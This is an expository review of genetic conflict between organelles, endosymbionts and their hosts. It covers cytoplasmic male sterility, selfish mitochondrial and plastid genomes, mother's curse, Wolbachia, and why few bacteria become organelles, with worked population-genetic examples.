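Most flowering plants are hermaphrodites that make both seeds and pollen. Their mitochondria usually reach the next generation only through seeds, so a mitochondrial mutation that stops a plant from making pollen does not reduce its own chance of being passed on. If the plant uses the saved resources to make more seeds, the mutation can spread. This condition, called cytoplasmic male sterility, turns hermaphrodites into females. Biologists call a population with both females and hermaphrodites gynodioecious.

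The arithmetic is very different for a nuclear mutation with the same effect. Suppose each hermaphrodite makes 100 seeds and its pollen fertilizes another 100 on other plants. A rare nuclear mutation is on only one of the plant's two copies of a chromosome, so it reaches half of these seeds. A mitochondrial mutation reaches every seed the plant makes but none that its pollen fathers. This table compares the hermaphrodite with a female that makes 12 percent more seeds:

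| | Hermaphrodite | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds made | 100 | 112 |
| Seeds fathered | 100 | 0 |
| Copies of a nuclear gene passed on | 100 | 56 |
| Copies of a mitochondrial gene passed on | 100 | 112 |

A nuclear gene for male sterility would spread only if females made more than 200 seeds, whereas a mitochondrial one spreads if they make more than 100. With a steady advantage of 12 percent, the mitochondrial gene would go from 1 percent of the population to half in about 41 generations.

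The 12 percent comes from *Widespread male sterility and trioecy in androdioecious Mercurialis annua*, which found that females of this small herb made at most 1.12 times as many seeds as hermaphrodites. All 64 crosses produced some females, which ruled out a single dominant nuclear gene. A recessive nuclear gene was still possible, but it would have needed either the twofold advantage or severe harm from self-fertilization, and the plants showed neither. The study therefore inferred cytoplasmic male sterility, but it did not identify the mitochondrial gene.

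The same reasoning applies to other species. *Sexual dimorphism and female advantage hypothesis in the gynomonoecious-gynodioecious Dianthus plumarius (Caryophyllaceae)* estimates that female flowers of this garden pink have an advantage of about 1.7, which is too small for nuclear control alone. Most gynodioecious species studied have cytoplasmic sterility genes, according to *Plantago species are emerging model organisms for functional genomics and stress biology*, though in some plantains nuclear genes also cause sterility.

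The same conflict seems to be less common in hermaphroditic animals, though they might be expected to have it too. *No evidence for strong cytonuclear conflict over sex allocation* looked for strong conflict of this kind in a flatworm and did not find it.

### Nuclear genes that restore pollen

As females spread, pollen becomes scarcer and each remaining hermaphrodite fathers more seeds. Suppose half the plants are female, and females still make 112 seeds each and hermaphrodites 100. Every 100 plants then make 10,600 seeds, and the 50 hermaphrodites father all of them, an average of 212 each. A rare nuclear mutation in a hermaphrodite passes to half of the 100 seeds the plant makes and half of the 212 it fathers, or 156 in total, while the same mutation in a female passes to 56.

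A nuclear mutation that restores a female's pollen would therefore leave almost three times as many copies. Biologists call such genes restorers. Many of the known restorers encode proteins that the plant sends into its mitochondria, where they reduce the amount of the sterility gene's product. The nucleus can thus suppress the organelle's harmful genes through the same import channels that help it run the organelle.

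If restorers did not lower a plant's fitness in some other way, they would spread to every plant and the females would disappear. *Silene, a versatile model system* therefore lists this loss of fitness among the conditions for females to persist. It also reports that mitochondrial genes vary more in *Silene* species with females than in those without, which suggests that selection has maintained several mitochondrial types.

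A population without females may still contain a sterility gene, because nuclear restorer genes hide its effect. *A Cryptic Cytoplasmic Male Sterility Unveils a Possible Gynodioecious Past* describes a hidden case in *Arabidopsis*, a plant whose flowers normally make both pollen and seeds. A cross can reveal such a gene by combining the sterilizing mitochondria with a nucleus that has no working restorer.

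The nuclear response can also involve several interacting genes. *Multilocus Sex Determination Revealed in Two Populations of Gynodioecious Wild Strawberry* proposes that one nuclear gene restores pollen, a second blocks the restorer, and a third also affects pollen production. Parts of this model are still hypothetical, including the mitochondrial gene.

### Competition between genomes in yeast

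In cytoplasmic male sterility, the mitochondrial gene spreads because the whole plant makes more seeds. A mitochondrial genome can also spread by outcompeting the other copies in the same cell.

Haig (2016) explains why selection inside a cell favours fast copying more strongly than good function. If one mitochondrial genome among 1,000 works 10 percent better than the rest, the cell's total output rises by only about 0.01 percent, and all the genomes share the benefit. But a genome that replicates 10 percent faster becomes more common itself. If its ratio to the others rises by 10 percent per round of copying, it can grow from 1 percent of the cell's mitochondrial genomes to half in about 48 rounds, even if it impairs the cell.

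Baker's yeast provides a clear example because it can live without respiration. Mutants that have lost much of their mitochondrial DNA grow slowly into small colonies, so biologists call them petites. Yeast inherits mitochondria from both parents. When a petite mates with a normal cell, often most of the offspring are petite too, even though the normal parent contributed a working mitochondrial genome.

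Kashko, Muravyov and colleagues (2025), in *Inheritance bias of deletion-harbouring mtDNA in yeast*, crossed 22 petite strains with normal yeast. Between 19.4 and 90.2 percent of the offspring were petite, depending on the strain. With a previously isolated "hypersuppressive" strain, about 99 percent were petite. That strain had kept only about 2,200 base pairs of mitochondrial DNA, including sites where copying can begin.

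Petite cells contain more copies of mitochondrial DNA than normal cells, so their DNA might predominate after a cross simply because it starts out in the majority. To test this, Kashko and colleagues simulated how dividing cells would distribute the two kinds of DNA if neither had an advantage. The head start explained only part of the result. For most strains, the simulation matched the crosses only if the damaged DNA also had an advantage inside the cell. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because two methods of counting the copies gave quite different numbers, but some advantage remained when the researchers varied the model's assumptions.

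Petites are rare in nature because they grow poorly, but *The Red Queen in mitochondria* describes laboratory populations in which they spread when the yeast regularly mated with unrelated partners. Mating lets the damaged mitochondrial DNA reach new cell lineages, much as horizontal transmission lets a parasite reach new hosts.

### A deletion that persists in worms

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* inherits its mitochondria from its mother, so a harmful mitochondrial genome can't reach new lineages by mating. Even so, a harmful genome called *uaDf5* has persisted in laboratory worms for many generations. It lacks 11 genes and makes up about 60 percent of the mitochondrial DNA in worms that carry it. A worm could not survive with *uaDf5* alone. *A persistent mitochondrial deletion reduces fitness and sperm performance in heteroplasmic populations* reports that carriers lay eggs more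 slowly and have slower sperm.

Gitschlag, Tate and Patel (2020), in *Nutrient status shapes selfish mitochondrial genome dynamics across different levels of selection*, separated competition inside worms from competition between them. They first followed 30 lineages in isolation from parent to adult offspring. Embryos had a smaller share of *uaDf5* than their parents, but the share rose as they grew, and by adulthood it was slightly higher on average than in the parents. The rise was smaller when the parent already had a lot of *uaDf5*, which helps explain why *uaDf5* doesn't take over completely.

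Researchers then put worms carrying the *uaDf5* deletion on the same plates as normal worms for 10 generations. The proportion of carriers fell in all eight populations. In control populations made up only of carriers, *uaDf5* stayed near 60 percent. The deletion therefore spreads inside worms but puts its carriers at a disadvantage against normal worms.

*Regulation of Mitochondrial Genome Inheritance by Autophagy and Ubiquitin-Proteasome System* concluded that *uaDf5* has no copying advantage because its share stays stable during development. Gitschlag and colleagues corrected this interpretation when they found that the share falls considerably in embryos and later rises, with the two changes nearly canceling out over a generation.

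Food affects both kinds of competition. On a restricted diet, *uaDf5* did not increase between embryo and adult. Scarce food also made carriers compete less well against normal worms, but only if the worms lacked DAF-16, a protein that helps them cope with stress. A host that tolerates hunger well may therefore tolerate a selfish genome for longer.

The harm to the host can be large. *Friend turned foe* (Sequeira, O’Keefe and colleagues, 2024) describes a deletion that arose by chance in a laboratory line of worms and came to be present in 81.7 percent of the line's mitochondrial DNA copies. In competition with normal worms, carriers had about 40 percent lower fitness. At that rate, carriers would fall from half of a mixed population to 1 percent in about nine generations.

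Sequeira and colleagues tested whether the deletion had become common by luck. They started 15 lines from the offspring of a worm in which 34 percent of the mitochondrial DNA carried the deletion, and kept only one worm per line in each generation so that worms could not compete. The deletion still showed a strong transmission bias, which luck would not produce across many lines.

Population size should therefore matter, because selection between worms is weaker in small populations. Phillips, Coleman-Hulbert and colleagues tested this in a related species, *C. briggsae*, with populations of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 worms (*Selfish Mitochondrial DNA Proliferates and Diversifies*, 2015). Over as many as 50 generations, selfish deletions spread in small populations but not in large ones.

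### A defective genome that destroys fly populations

In fruit flies, a selfish mitochondrial genome can wipe out the population that carries it. Ma and O'Farrell (2016), in *Selfish drive can trump function when animal mitochondrial genomes compete*, studied a mitochondrial genome with a faulty respiration gene. Flies with only this genome die at 29 °C. When flies also carry a closely related working genome, the faulty one becomes less common at that temperature.

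The opposite happened when Ma and O'Farrell paired the faulty genome with a more distantly related working one. The faulty genome rose from around 20 percent to 90 percent in four generations, according to *A battle for transmission*. The flies did well while enough of the working genome remained, then died as it disappeared. This happened in four of five lines at 29 °C.

The fifth line survived because the two genomes had recombined. The new genome had the working respiration gene from one and the non-coding region, where copying begins, from the faulty one. It then became the most common genome in the line. This suggests that the faulty genome's advantage came from its non-coding region, probably because that region made copying more efficient, though the exact mechanism is unknown.

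Ma and O'Farrell also put mitochondria from another species, *Drosophila yakuba*, into the common laboratory fly, *D. melanogaster*. At 29 °C, the *D. yakuba* mitochondrial genome persisted at about 4 percent for more than 30 generations because it supplied a working copy of a gene that was faulty in the flies' own mitochondrial genome. At a lower temperature, where the faulty gene still worked, the *D. yakuba* genome disappeared within two generations.

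The researchers used an enzyme to destroy the *D. melanogaster* mitochondrial DNA, leaving flies with only the *D. yakuba* mitochondrial genome. These flies were as healthy as normal ones, which suggests that the *D. yakuba* genome had not been displaced because it works badly with *D. melanogaster* nuclear genes. When the researchers reintroduced *D. melanogaster* mitochondrial genomes, even ones that made flies much less healthy, those genomes displaced the *D. yakuba* genome again at the lower temperature.

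Nuclear genes can change which mitochondrial genome takes over. *A Genome-wide Screen Reveals that Reducing Mitochondrial DNA Polymerase Can Promote Elimination* repeated the lethal pairing in two fly lines. When the working genome had fallen to about 10 percent of the mitochondrial DNA, the researchers removed one of each fly's two copies of the nuclear gene for the enzyme that copies mitochondrial DNA. Within five generations, the working genome had risen to 100 percent.

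These experiments strongly demonstrate that a selfish genome can outcompete a working one, but they don't show how often this happens in nature. The researchers combined the genomes by injecting material from one embryo into another. Flies normally inherit mitochondria only from their mothers, so genomes from such different lineages would rarely occur in the same fly.

### Competing plastids in evening primroses

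Evening primroses regularly inherit plastids from both parents, so different plastid genomes meet in nature. Biologists have sorted these genomes into five types according to how well they work with different nuclei. Two types are strong competitors, one is intermediate and two are weak.

Sobanski, Giavalisco and colleagues (2019), in *Chloroplast competition is controlled by lipid biosynthesis in evening primroses*, looked for the genes responsible. They crossed plants that had green plastids with plants that had white mutant plastids. To measure how well the green plastids competed, they used the proportion of seedlings with both green and white patches, which had inherited plastids from both parents.

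The researchers compared 14 natural plastid genomes and found four regions associated with competitive strength, but the association was no longer significant once they accounted for how closely the plastids were related. They therefore mutated a strong plastid and obtained 24 variants that differed in competitive strength. Mutations in *accD* and *ycf2* correlated with these differences. The *accD* gene encodes part of the enzyme that starts fatty acid production, and mutations in *ycf2* also altered that enzyme's activity.

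Strong and weak plastids had similar amounts of DNA, so faster DNA copying doesn't explain the difference in strength, though it may in yeast and flies. Sobanski and colleagues measured 102 lipids and related molecules, and 20 of them helped to predict a plastid's strength. They suggest that lipids in the plastid's outer membranes affect how fast it divides or how stable it is, but they did not test this directly.

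The variants grew normally, so being a strong competitor is not harmful in itself. But a strong plastid can do harm by spreading into hybrids whose nuclei it works badly with, and by carrying harmful genes along. Strong plastids have replaced weak ones in many evening primrose species, but *A photosynthesis operon in the chloroplast genome drives speciation in evening primroses* notes that some older, weaker types survive, probably because they suit particular habitats.

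### Mother's curse

Maternal inheritance can also harm animals, even when no mitochondrial genome copies itself faster than the others. A mitochondrial mutation that made females 1 percent more fertile and males 50 percent less fertile could spread, because males don't pass on their mitochondria. Biologists call the resulting build-up of male-harming mutations mother's curse.

Mitochondrial mutations that harm males in species with separate sexes differ from cytoplasmic male sterility because the harm need not benefit the mitochondria. A hermaphroditic plant that loses its pollen can put the freed resources into seeds, whereas a sterile male has no seeds or eggs to put them into.

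Fruit flies provide most of the evidence. In *A mitochondrial DNA hypomorph of cytochrome oxidase specifically impairs male fertility*, Patel and colleagues bred flies under conditions that removed selection for male function. They found a mitochondrial mutation that reduced male fertility but had no detectable effect on how many offspring females had. Several other nuclear backgrounds restored the males' fertility, much as restorer genes do in plants.

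This confirms that such mutations exist, but Patel and colleagues later found that this one had already been present at moderate frequency in their laboratory stock before the experiment. They found no sign that it helped the mitochondria spread.

*Evolutionary genetics of the mitochondrial genome* cites several fly studies in which differences in mitochondrial DNA affected males more than females. *Mother's curse is pervasive across a large mitonuclear Drosophila panel* concludes that this effect is widespread in the flies it examined.

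Critics doubt that mother's curse is widespread in animals. *Mother’s Curse effects on lifespan and aging* finds support in only a few groups, and studies of many of those groups have also produced contradictory results. Nearly all the animals with supporting evidence have sex chromosomes, which can cause differences between males and females that look like mother's curse. *Temperature-Sensitive Reproduction and the Physiological and Evolutionary Potential for Mother’s Curse* calls the evidence for stronger effects in men sparse, and notes that other researchers have questioned early reports linking mitochondrial mutations to male infertility.

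The theory seems sound, and the fly mutation is a convincing example. But harmful mutations may usually harm both sexes, and nuclear genes may hide or compensate for many that harm only males, so it is unclear how much damage mother's curse does outside the laboratory.

### Inheritance from one parent

Inheritance from one parent prevents a selfish organelle genome from spreading through mating. Suppose a rare genome takes over in every offspring of a carrier but reduces the carrier's number of surviving offspring by a fraction *s*. If either parent can transmit it, each carrier mates with a non-carrier and all their offspring become carriers. The number of carriers changes each generation by a factor of

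2(1 − *s*)

relative to the rest of the population. With *s* = 0.3 the factor is 1.4, so the genome spreads despite the harm. If only mothers transmit it, the 2 disappears and the factor is 0.7, so the genome declines.

The behaviour of petites in outcrossing yeast fits this prediction, but it is less certain that inheritance from one parent evolved to prevent such conflict. *Selection against heteroplasmy explains the evolution of uniparental inheritance of mitochondria* says it is unresolved why this inheritance evolved, and favours another explanation, that having different mitochondrial genomes in the same cell is itself harmful.

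Inheritance from one parent is also an incomplete restraint on selfish organelle genes. *Clade-Specific Plastid Inheritance Patterns Including Frequent Biparental Inheritance in Passiflora Interspecific Crosses* cites surveys of pollen from nearly 300 flowering plant species, about 20 percent of which could inherit plastids from both parents. Inheritance from one parent also doesn't stop a selfish genome from increasing within a maternal line, as *uaDf5* does. And it makes cytoplasmic male sterility and mother's curse possible, because it removes any direct penalty for harming pollen or males.

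### The bottleneck in egg production

In many animals, only a small sample of the mother's mitochondrial genomes contributes to each egg. This bottleneck increases the variation among eggs that selection can act on.

Suppose half of a mother's mitochondrial genomes are defective. If each egg's mitochondrial DNA descends from four copies picked at random, one egg in 16 gets only working copies and one in 16 gets only defective ones. If it descends from 1,000 copies, about half the copies in nearly every egg are defective. With the smaller sample, the eggs or offspring with the most defective copies can die, eliminating many defective genomes, while some of their siblings start life with none.

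Biologists have good evidence that the bottleneck occurs in mammals, but their estimates of its size vary widely. Its benefit depends on selection afterwards, because the sampling is random and as likely to increase the share of defective copies as to reduce it. In the long run, a narrow bottleneck also speeds up Muller's ratchet.

When Kashko and colleagues put petite yeast through a bottleneck by growing new colonies from single cells, some colonies had lost even more mitochondrial DNA, and the colonies often differed from the parent strain in how strongly they passed on the petite condition. The petite cells had no complete mitochondrial genome left, so selection could not restore one.

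### Selective removal of faulty mitochondria

Some animals also remove faulty mitochondrial genomes while making eggs. To do this, the cell must link a defect in a mitochondrion to the DNA that caused it. That is difficult when mitochondria are joined in a network, because working genomes can supply proteins that hide the effects of defective genomes.

*Mitochondrial function in development and disease* describes how fruit flies reduce defective mitochondrial DNA early in egg production. The mitochondrial network breaks into small pieces that each contain few copies of the DNA, so a piece with defective DNA is more likely to work badly. The defective DNA then becomes less common before copying starts again. When researchers interfered with the fragmentation, more of the defective DNA remained. They saw no cells dying at this stage, so selection seems to act on the mitochondria rather than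 on whole egg cells.

This is good evidence for selective removal in flies, and the lower share of *uaDf5* in worm embryos suggests something similar. But in both animals a selfish genome can recover from these losses. *uaDf5* increases again as the worm grows, and the faulty fly genome eliminated its distantly related competitor even though the flies could presumably still remove faulty genomes as usual. A mitochondrial genome that harms only males would also escape removal, provided its mitochondria work normally while the egg is developing.

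### Mitochondria and cell death

Mitochondria also help kill cells. In one common form of apoptosis in animals, pores open in the outer mitochondrial membrane and release cytochrome c, a protein that normally carries electrons during respiration. In the cytosol, it helps activate enzymes that dismantle the cell.

Some biologists suspect that this is a relic of a time when the bacterium could kill its host. *Relationship troubles at the mitochondrial level* raises the possibility that early mitochondria, if they were parasites, sometimes killed their host cells. A bacterium that could escape and infect another cell might have benefited from killing a failing host.

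Today's mitochondria die with the cell, and the nucleus encodes cytochrome c and the proteins that form the pores. Animals seem to have added most of the mitochondrial proteins for apoptosis later. Some parts of the system may be older, so a hostile origin for apoptosis remains possible. But animals benefit from removing damaged or infected cells, which is enough to explain why they have kept apoptosis.

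## How often dependence ends in an organelle

Only four bacteria are known to have become organelles, in the sense that they rely on many host proteins and reproduce only with their hosts. They are the ancestors of mitochondria, plastids, the chromatophore and the nitroplast. This table compares them with seven endosymbionts that have not become organelles, at least so far.

| Endosymbiont | Age | Can the host live without it? | Does the host control its division? | Could it live free again? | Has anything replaced it? | Remaining conflict |
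|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondria | About 2 billion years | Almost never | Yes | No | Bacterial genes took over its last job in *Monocercomonoides* | Male sterility in plants, selfish deletions |
| Plastids | 1.05–1.8 billion years | Rarely | Yes | No | Stronger plastids, in evening primroses | Competition between plastid types |
| Chromatophore | 90–140 million years | No | Probably | No | Not known | None reported |
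| Nitroplast | About 91 million years | In culture, with added nitrogen compounds | Probably | Probably not | Not known | None reported |
| Diazoplast | 12–35 million years | Unclear | Perhaps, through nutrients | Probably not | Not known | None reported |
| Bacterium in *Angomonas* | 40–120 million years | In one strain | Yes | Probably not | Not known | None reported |
| *Buchnera* in aphids | 150–200 million years | Not without a substitute | Partly, through nutrients | No | A yeast-like fungus, in a few aphids | Selfish mutants expected |
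| *Sodalis* in grain weevils | Under 30,000 years or about 20 million | Yes, in the laboratory | Suppresses it | Nobody has managed it | Not known, but it replaced *Nardonella* | Shortens the lives of starving weevils |
| Bacteria in Jeon's amoebae | Since 1966 | No, after about 18 months | Unknown | Unknown | Not known | Killed many amoebae at first |
| Algae in *Paramecium bursaria* | Unknown | Yes | Limits their number | Yes | Not known | Host digests algae |
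| *Wolbachia* in insects | Often recent in any one species | Usually | Partly | No | Hosts seem to lose it often | Kills males, spoils matings |

All four organelles import hundreds of host proteins, including some that do jobs the endosymbiont can no longer do. None of the other seven is known to import more than a handful. This contrast is partly circular, because an endosymbiont must import many host proteins to count as an organelle.

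Age, host dependence, host control of division and genome size do not separate organelles from other endosymbionts. The endosymbiont *Buchnera* is probably older than the chromatophore, which is an organelle. Jeon's amoebae came to need their bacterial endosymbionts within two years, whereas *Braarudosphaera* can still lose its nitroplast, an organelle. In *Angomonas*, the host controls its endosymbiont's division with very few proteins. The insect endosymbiont *Nasuia* has 137 protein-coding genes, fewer than some plastids have, according to *Obligate intracellular bacterial pathogens as major players in the metabolic integration of organelles* (Ball, Baurain and colleagues, 2025).

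Importing host proteins may also make an endosymbiont harder to replace. The clearest cases of replacement by an unrelated microbe are in insects and *Euplotes*, whose endosymbionts, as far as anyone knows, import few host proteins. *Dynamics of Insect–Microbiome Interaction Influence Host and Microbial Symbiont* notes that a yeast-like fungus has replaced even *Buchnera* in the aphid *Cerataphis brasiliensis*. But two of the four organelles are fairly young and occur in few species, so they may have had fewer chances to be replaced.

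### Four origins among a great many

Nobody knows how many times a bacterium has started living inside a eukaryotic cell. Husnik, Tashyreva and colleagues (2021), in *Bacterial and archaeal symbioses with protists*, find symbioses in nearly all well-studied major groups of eukaryotes, and some of these groups host many lineages of bacteria. Protists are eukaryotes other than animals, plants and fungi, and most are single-celled. Small free-living protists are hard to grow and little studied, so the true number must be much larger than the known one.

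The count of organelles is incomplete too. Oceanographers considered the nitroplast an ordinary cyanobacterium for years before anyone surveyed its proteins. Still, organelles would remain a rare outcome unless the number of known origins rose enormously.

Counting species instead of origins makes the change from bacterium to organelle look common. Nearly every eukaryotic species has mitochondria, because all eukaryotes descend from one merger. Yet the change may have happened in only a tiny fraction of the cases where a bacterium began living inside a host.

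Ball and colleagues argue that dependence rarely ends in an organelle because the bacterium has to begin in the right role. The ancestors of the nitroplast and the diazoplast could photosynthesize, but once they lived on nutrients from their hosts, mutations destroyed genes they would have needed to become plastids. Lost genes seldom come back, so the first exchange between the partners limits what the bacterium can later become.

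A bacterium also needs a way to receive host proteins. Ball and colleagues favor a hypothesis in which import began as a defense. Early eukaryotes probably attacked bacteria with antimicrobial peptides, and some bacteria may have survived by taking the peptides in and cutting them up. If a host gene landed next to the gene for such a peptide, the cell would make a single protein from both. The bacterium would take in the whole protein, cut off the peptide and be left with a working host protein. The labels that direct proteins to mitochondria and plastids resemble these peptides, which gives the hypothesis some support, though the chromatophore and the nitroplast use quite different labels.

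Athreya, Czuppon and Gokhale (2025), in *The Evolution of Dependence and Cohesion in Incipient Endosymbioses*, offer a more general explanation. In their mathematical model, each partner has two traits that run from 0 to 1. One, *Q*, is how far it has given up growing alone, and the other, *a*, is how closely it ties its reproduction to its partner's. With *H* for host and *S* for endosymbiont, the joined pair reproduces at a rate of

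*r* × *Q*ₕ × *Q*ₛ × *a*ₕ × *a*ₛ

where *r* is the highest rate possible. If all four traits are at 0.5, the pair reproduces at only a sixteenth of that rate, while each partner has already lost half its ability to grow alone. A half-finished merger can therefore be worse than none. The model also shows that the process can stall before completion when the environment supports only a limited number of joined pairs.

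Early in the model, mutual dependence evolves faster than joint reproduction. Fig trees and the wasps that pollinate them, for example, stopped at that stage. They need each other but reproduce separately. The result depends on assuming that whatever helps a partner inside the pair harms it outside the pair. Some mutations probably help the pair without this harm, which would make mergers easier than they are in the model.

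### *Wolbachia*, which depends on its hosts and still harms them

*Wolbachia* cannot live outside its hosts and passes mainly from mother to offspring, yet in many insects it kills males or prevents eggs from hatching. It is also common. *Deep data mining reveals variable abundance and distribution of microbial reproductive manipulators* (Medina, Russell and Corbett-Detig, 2023) reports a search for its DNA in about 32,000 sets of published sequences from arthropods (insects, spiders, crustaceans and their relatives) and nematode worms. The search found it in 179 of 1,299 arthropod species, or 14 percent.

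That is an undercount, because *Wolbachia* may infect only a few members of a species, and for many species the data included only a few samples. After correcting for this, Medina and colleagues estimated that 44 percent of arthropod species carry it, with a 95 percent interval of 29 to 61 percent. Earlier estimates ranged from 11 to 76 percent. Their estimate for nematodes is 34 percent, but it is very uncertain, with an interval of 5 to 69 percent.

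The best-studied effect is cytoplasmic incompatibility, in which many embryos die when a male with *Wolbachia* mates with a female without it. Hoffmann and Cooper explain that two neighbouring bacterial genes cause this. The product of *cifB*, sometimes with that of *cifA*, acts in the male and makes the embryo die unless the mother carries *Wolbachia* with a matching *cifA*. Infected females can therefore mate with any male, while uninfected females lose eggs when they mate with an infected one.

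Suppose that infected females lay a fraction *c* fewer eggs, that a fraction *h* of the eggs from an incompatible mating die, and that a fraction *p* of the population is infected. For every egg an uninfected, unharmed female would produce, an infected female produces 1 − *c*, and an uninfected one in this population produces 1 − *hp*. If all the offspring of infected mothers inherit the bacterium, it spreads when

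*p* > *c*/*h*

If *Wolbachia* makes infected females lay 5 percent fewer eggs, and 50 percent of eggs die when an uninfected female mates with an infected male, the threshold is 10 percent of the population infected. *Wolbachia* declines below that threshold but takes over the population above it, even though it reduces the number of eggs each carrier lays.

Some strains of *Wolbachia* kill male embryos, turn males into females, or cause females to reproduce without mating. Males don't pass on *Wolbachia*, just as they don't pass on mitochondria, so the bacterium loses nothing by killing them, and their deaths may leave more food for their infected sisters.

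Hoffmann and Cooper nevertheless object to calling *Wolbachia* a manipulator. Because of the threshold, a harmful strain is unlikely to begin spreading, so they argue that strains causing incompatibility must usually have helped their hosts while still rare. The *cif* genes also often decay, which suggests that selection within a host species does little to preserve them. For most insects, nobody has measured *Wolbachia*'s overall effect on the host in the wild. The balance of harm and benefit can change within a few decades, as it did for the strain that came to raise its fruit flies' egg output.

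*Wolbachia* is most integrated with its hosts in filarial nematodes, the parasitic worms that cause river blindness and elephantiasis. Many of these worms cannot live without it. Biologists usually call this a mutualism, but Sullivan (2017) warns in *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis* that such dependence may instead be an addiction, because a bacterium can insert itself into a basic process in the host's cells that used to work well without it.

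Dependence on a host and inheritance through mothers are evidently not enough to turn a bacterium into an organelle. One likely reason *Wolbachia* has not become one is that it still moves between host species. Hoffmann and Cooper conclude that most of its present associations with hosts are short-lived on an evolutionary scale, so a strain can outlast a host lineage that it harms or that gets rid of it.

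*Wolbachia* belongs to the Rickettsiales. In 2020, *Metabolic Contributions of an Alphaproteobacterial Endosymbiont in the Apicomplexan Cardiosporidium cionae* still called this group the likely closest relatives of mitochondria. Newer gene trees mostly put mitochondria on a separate branch, so how *Wolbachia* lives is weak evidence about the ancestor of mitochondria.

The Rickettsiales are still a useful contrast. Husnik and colleagues call them "professional symbionts", since almost all of them live inside cells and they adapted to doing so in protists before they infected insects. They have spread through most groups of eukaryotes in a pattern that does not follow the hosts' family tree. A lineage can apparently specialize in living inside cells for a very long time without becoming an organelle, provided it can keep finding new hosts.

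### Associations that left no trace

The surviving cases are a biased sample of the ones that began. Consider a purely hypothetical set of 1,000 bacteria, each of which gets into a different host lineage and cannot move to another:

| What happens (invented numbers) | Associations | Visible after 100 million years? |
|---|---|---|
| The host kills the bacterium or fails to pass it on | 700 | No |
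| The bacterium multiplies until the host lineage dies out | 200 | No |
| The two persist, with continuing harm to the host | 40 | Yes |
| The host absorbs the bacterium | 60 | Yes |

Absorption happened in 6 percent of cases, and the bacterium destroyed its host more than three times as often. But absorption accounts for 60 of the 100 survivors, so a biologist who found them all would wrongly conclude that it is the usual result.

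The real proportions are unknown, but early failure seems to be common. Hoffmann and Cooper think that most encounters between microbes and possible hosts last about one generation. In the fungus experiments, *E. coli* never reached the spores, and even the better-adapted bacteria soon disappeared once the researchers stopped selecting for them.

Harmful bacteria that can infect new hosts, such as the one that causes typhus, are still around. Those that harmed a host they could not leave are missing from the record. Those are the cases in which a dependent party destroyed what it depended on, so old endosymbioses cannot show how often that happens. They can show only that it is avoidable, and what the pairs that avoided it have in common.

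Experiments partly solve this problem, because researchers see the failures as well as the successes. But researchers have run few of them, and most used selection to keep the pair together.

### Who benefits

Even the endosymbionts that survived may not be examples of mutual benefit. In *Endosymbiosis: the feeling is not mutual*, Keeling and McCutcheon (2017) questioned the assumption that mutual benefit explains nutritional endosymbioses and organelles. Husnik and colleagues, who include Keeling, instead describe endosymbioses as continuing power struggles whose outcomes depend on circumstances.

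In evolutionary terms, a bacterium benefits from its host if it leaves more descendants inside the host than it would outside. Researchers have almost never measured this. Whether the bacterium benefits can also depend on the timescale. An insect may feed and shelter a bacterium for thousands of generations while the bacterium's genome decays, and then replace it. Husnik and colleagues compare the bacterium's position to that of a prisoner on death row.

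They distinguish between two kinds of association. In the first, the host drives the association and exploits the bacterium, which usually has recent free-living ancestors. In the second, the Rickettsiales and similar specialists drive it, often exploiting a series of hosts. They suspect that true mutualism between microbes is extremely rare over long periods, if it exists at all.

*Ornithocercus*, a single-celled marine predator, keeps cyanobacteria in a chamber on its surface and eventually eats them. The arrangement is stable and the cyanobacteria multiply, but Husnik and colleagues see no more mutual benefit in it than in cattle farming. The University of British Columbia's *Hostage situation or harmony?* (2017) describes the bacteria inside the protist *Euplotes* as hostages that the host takes up and later replaces.

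The best direct test compared how well *Paramecium bursaria* and its green algae, which can live apart, did with and without each other at different light levels (Lowe, Minter and colleagues, 2016, *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis*). The algae harmed the host in low light but benefited it as the light increased. (Other comparisons, which Kamal and colleagues cite, found the host worse off without algae in every condition.) The algae did worse inside the host than alone at every light level. Kiers and West add in a commentary, *Evolution: Welcome to Symbiont Prison*, that the algae can do little to retaliate.

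The experiment had no predators, however, and the Microbiology Society's interview about the study, *Friends with benefits, or exploitation?*, raises the possibility that the host protects the algae from them in nature. If free algae in a pond usually get eaten, algae could be better off growing slowly inside *Paramecium*. The experiment is strong evidence of exploitation under the conditions it tested, but settling the matter would require repeating it with predators.

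A relationship that starts as exploitation may also come to benefit both sides. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* (Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues, 2019) argues that many mutualisms may have begun with a host that gained at its partner's expense. As the partner adapted to life inside the host, it would have become worse at living outside, until staying was better for it than leaving.

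### Partnership, domestication or enslavement

"Partnership" implies that both sides do better together. To establish this, researchers would have to show, with measurements in natural conditions, that each leaves more descendants with the other than without it. They could test this for *Paramecium* and its algae, but not for mitochondria, which have no free-living form to compare. A mitochondrion today cannot survive outside the cell, so using that as the baseline would make any treatment by the host look like a benefit.

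"Enslavement" implies that the host gains by holding the endosymbiont to a life in which it does worse than it would alone. Lowe and colleagues' results fit this description. Lynch and colleagues use the word for endosymbionts that evolve to supply the host at their own expense, and their theory gives a condition for it. Let *K* be the number of endosymbionts per host cell, α the advantage to the host of a slightly more generous endosymbiont, and β the advantage to an endosymbiont of being slightly more selfish than its neighbours. With strict vertical transmission, generosity wins if the host population *N* is larger than

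β*K*/α

If each cell has 1,000 endosymbionts and β is ten times α, the host population must exceed 10,000. With one endosymbiont per cell and the same ratio of β to α, it need only exceed 10.

Horizontal transmission changes this drastically. If a fraction *m* of hosts acquires an outside endosymbiont in each generation, the threshold becomes

β*K*/(α − 2*m*β)

In the same example, the threshold rises to 50,000 when *m* is 4 percent. At 5 percent the denominator is zero, and no host population is large enough. This fits the contrast between mitochondria and *Wolbachia*. But the model puts selfishness and generosity on a single scale, and it leaves out hosts such as *Angomonas* that directly control their symbionts' division.

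A host could also be subordinate to its bacterium. The single-celled *Bodo saltans* depends on a bacterium that seems to carry several toxin–antitoxin systems, according to *Bodo saltans (Kinetoplastida) is dependent on a novel Paracaedibacter-like endosymbiont*. Such a system makes a long-lasting toxin and a short-lived antidote, so a cell that loses the system can die from the remaining toxin. If the bacterium's toxins act on *Bodo* in this way, the host needs the bacterium only for the antidote to them. To show this, researchers would have to remove the bacterium, supply the antidote and see whether the host recovers.

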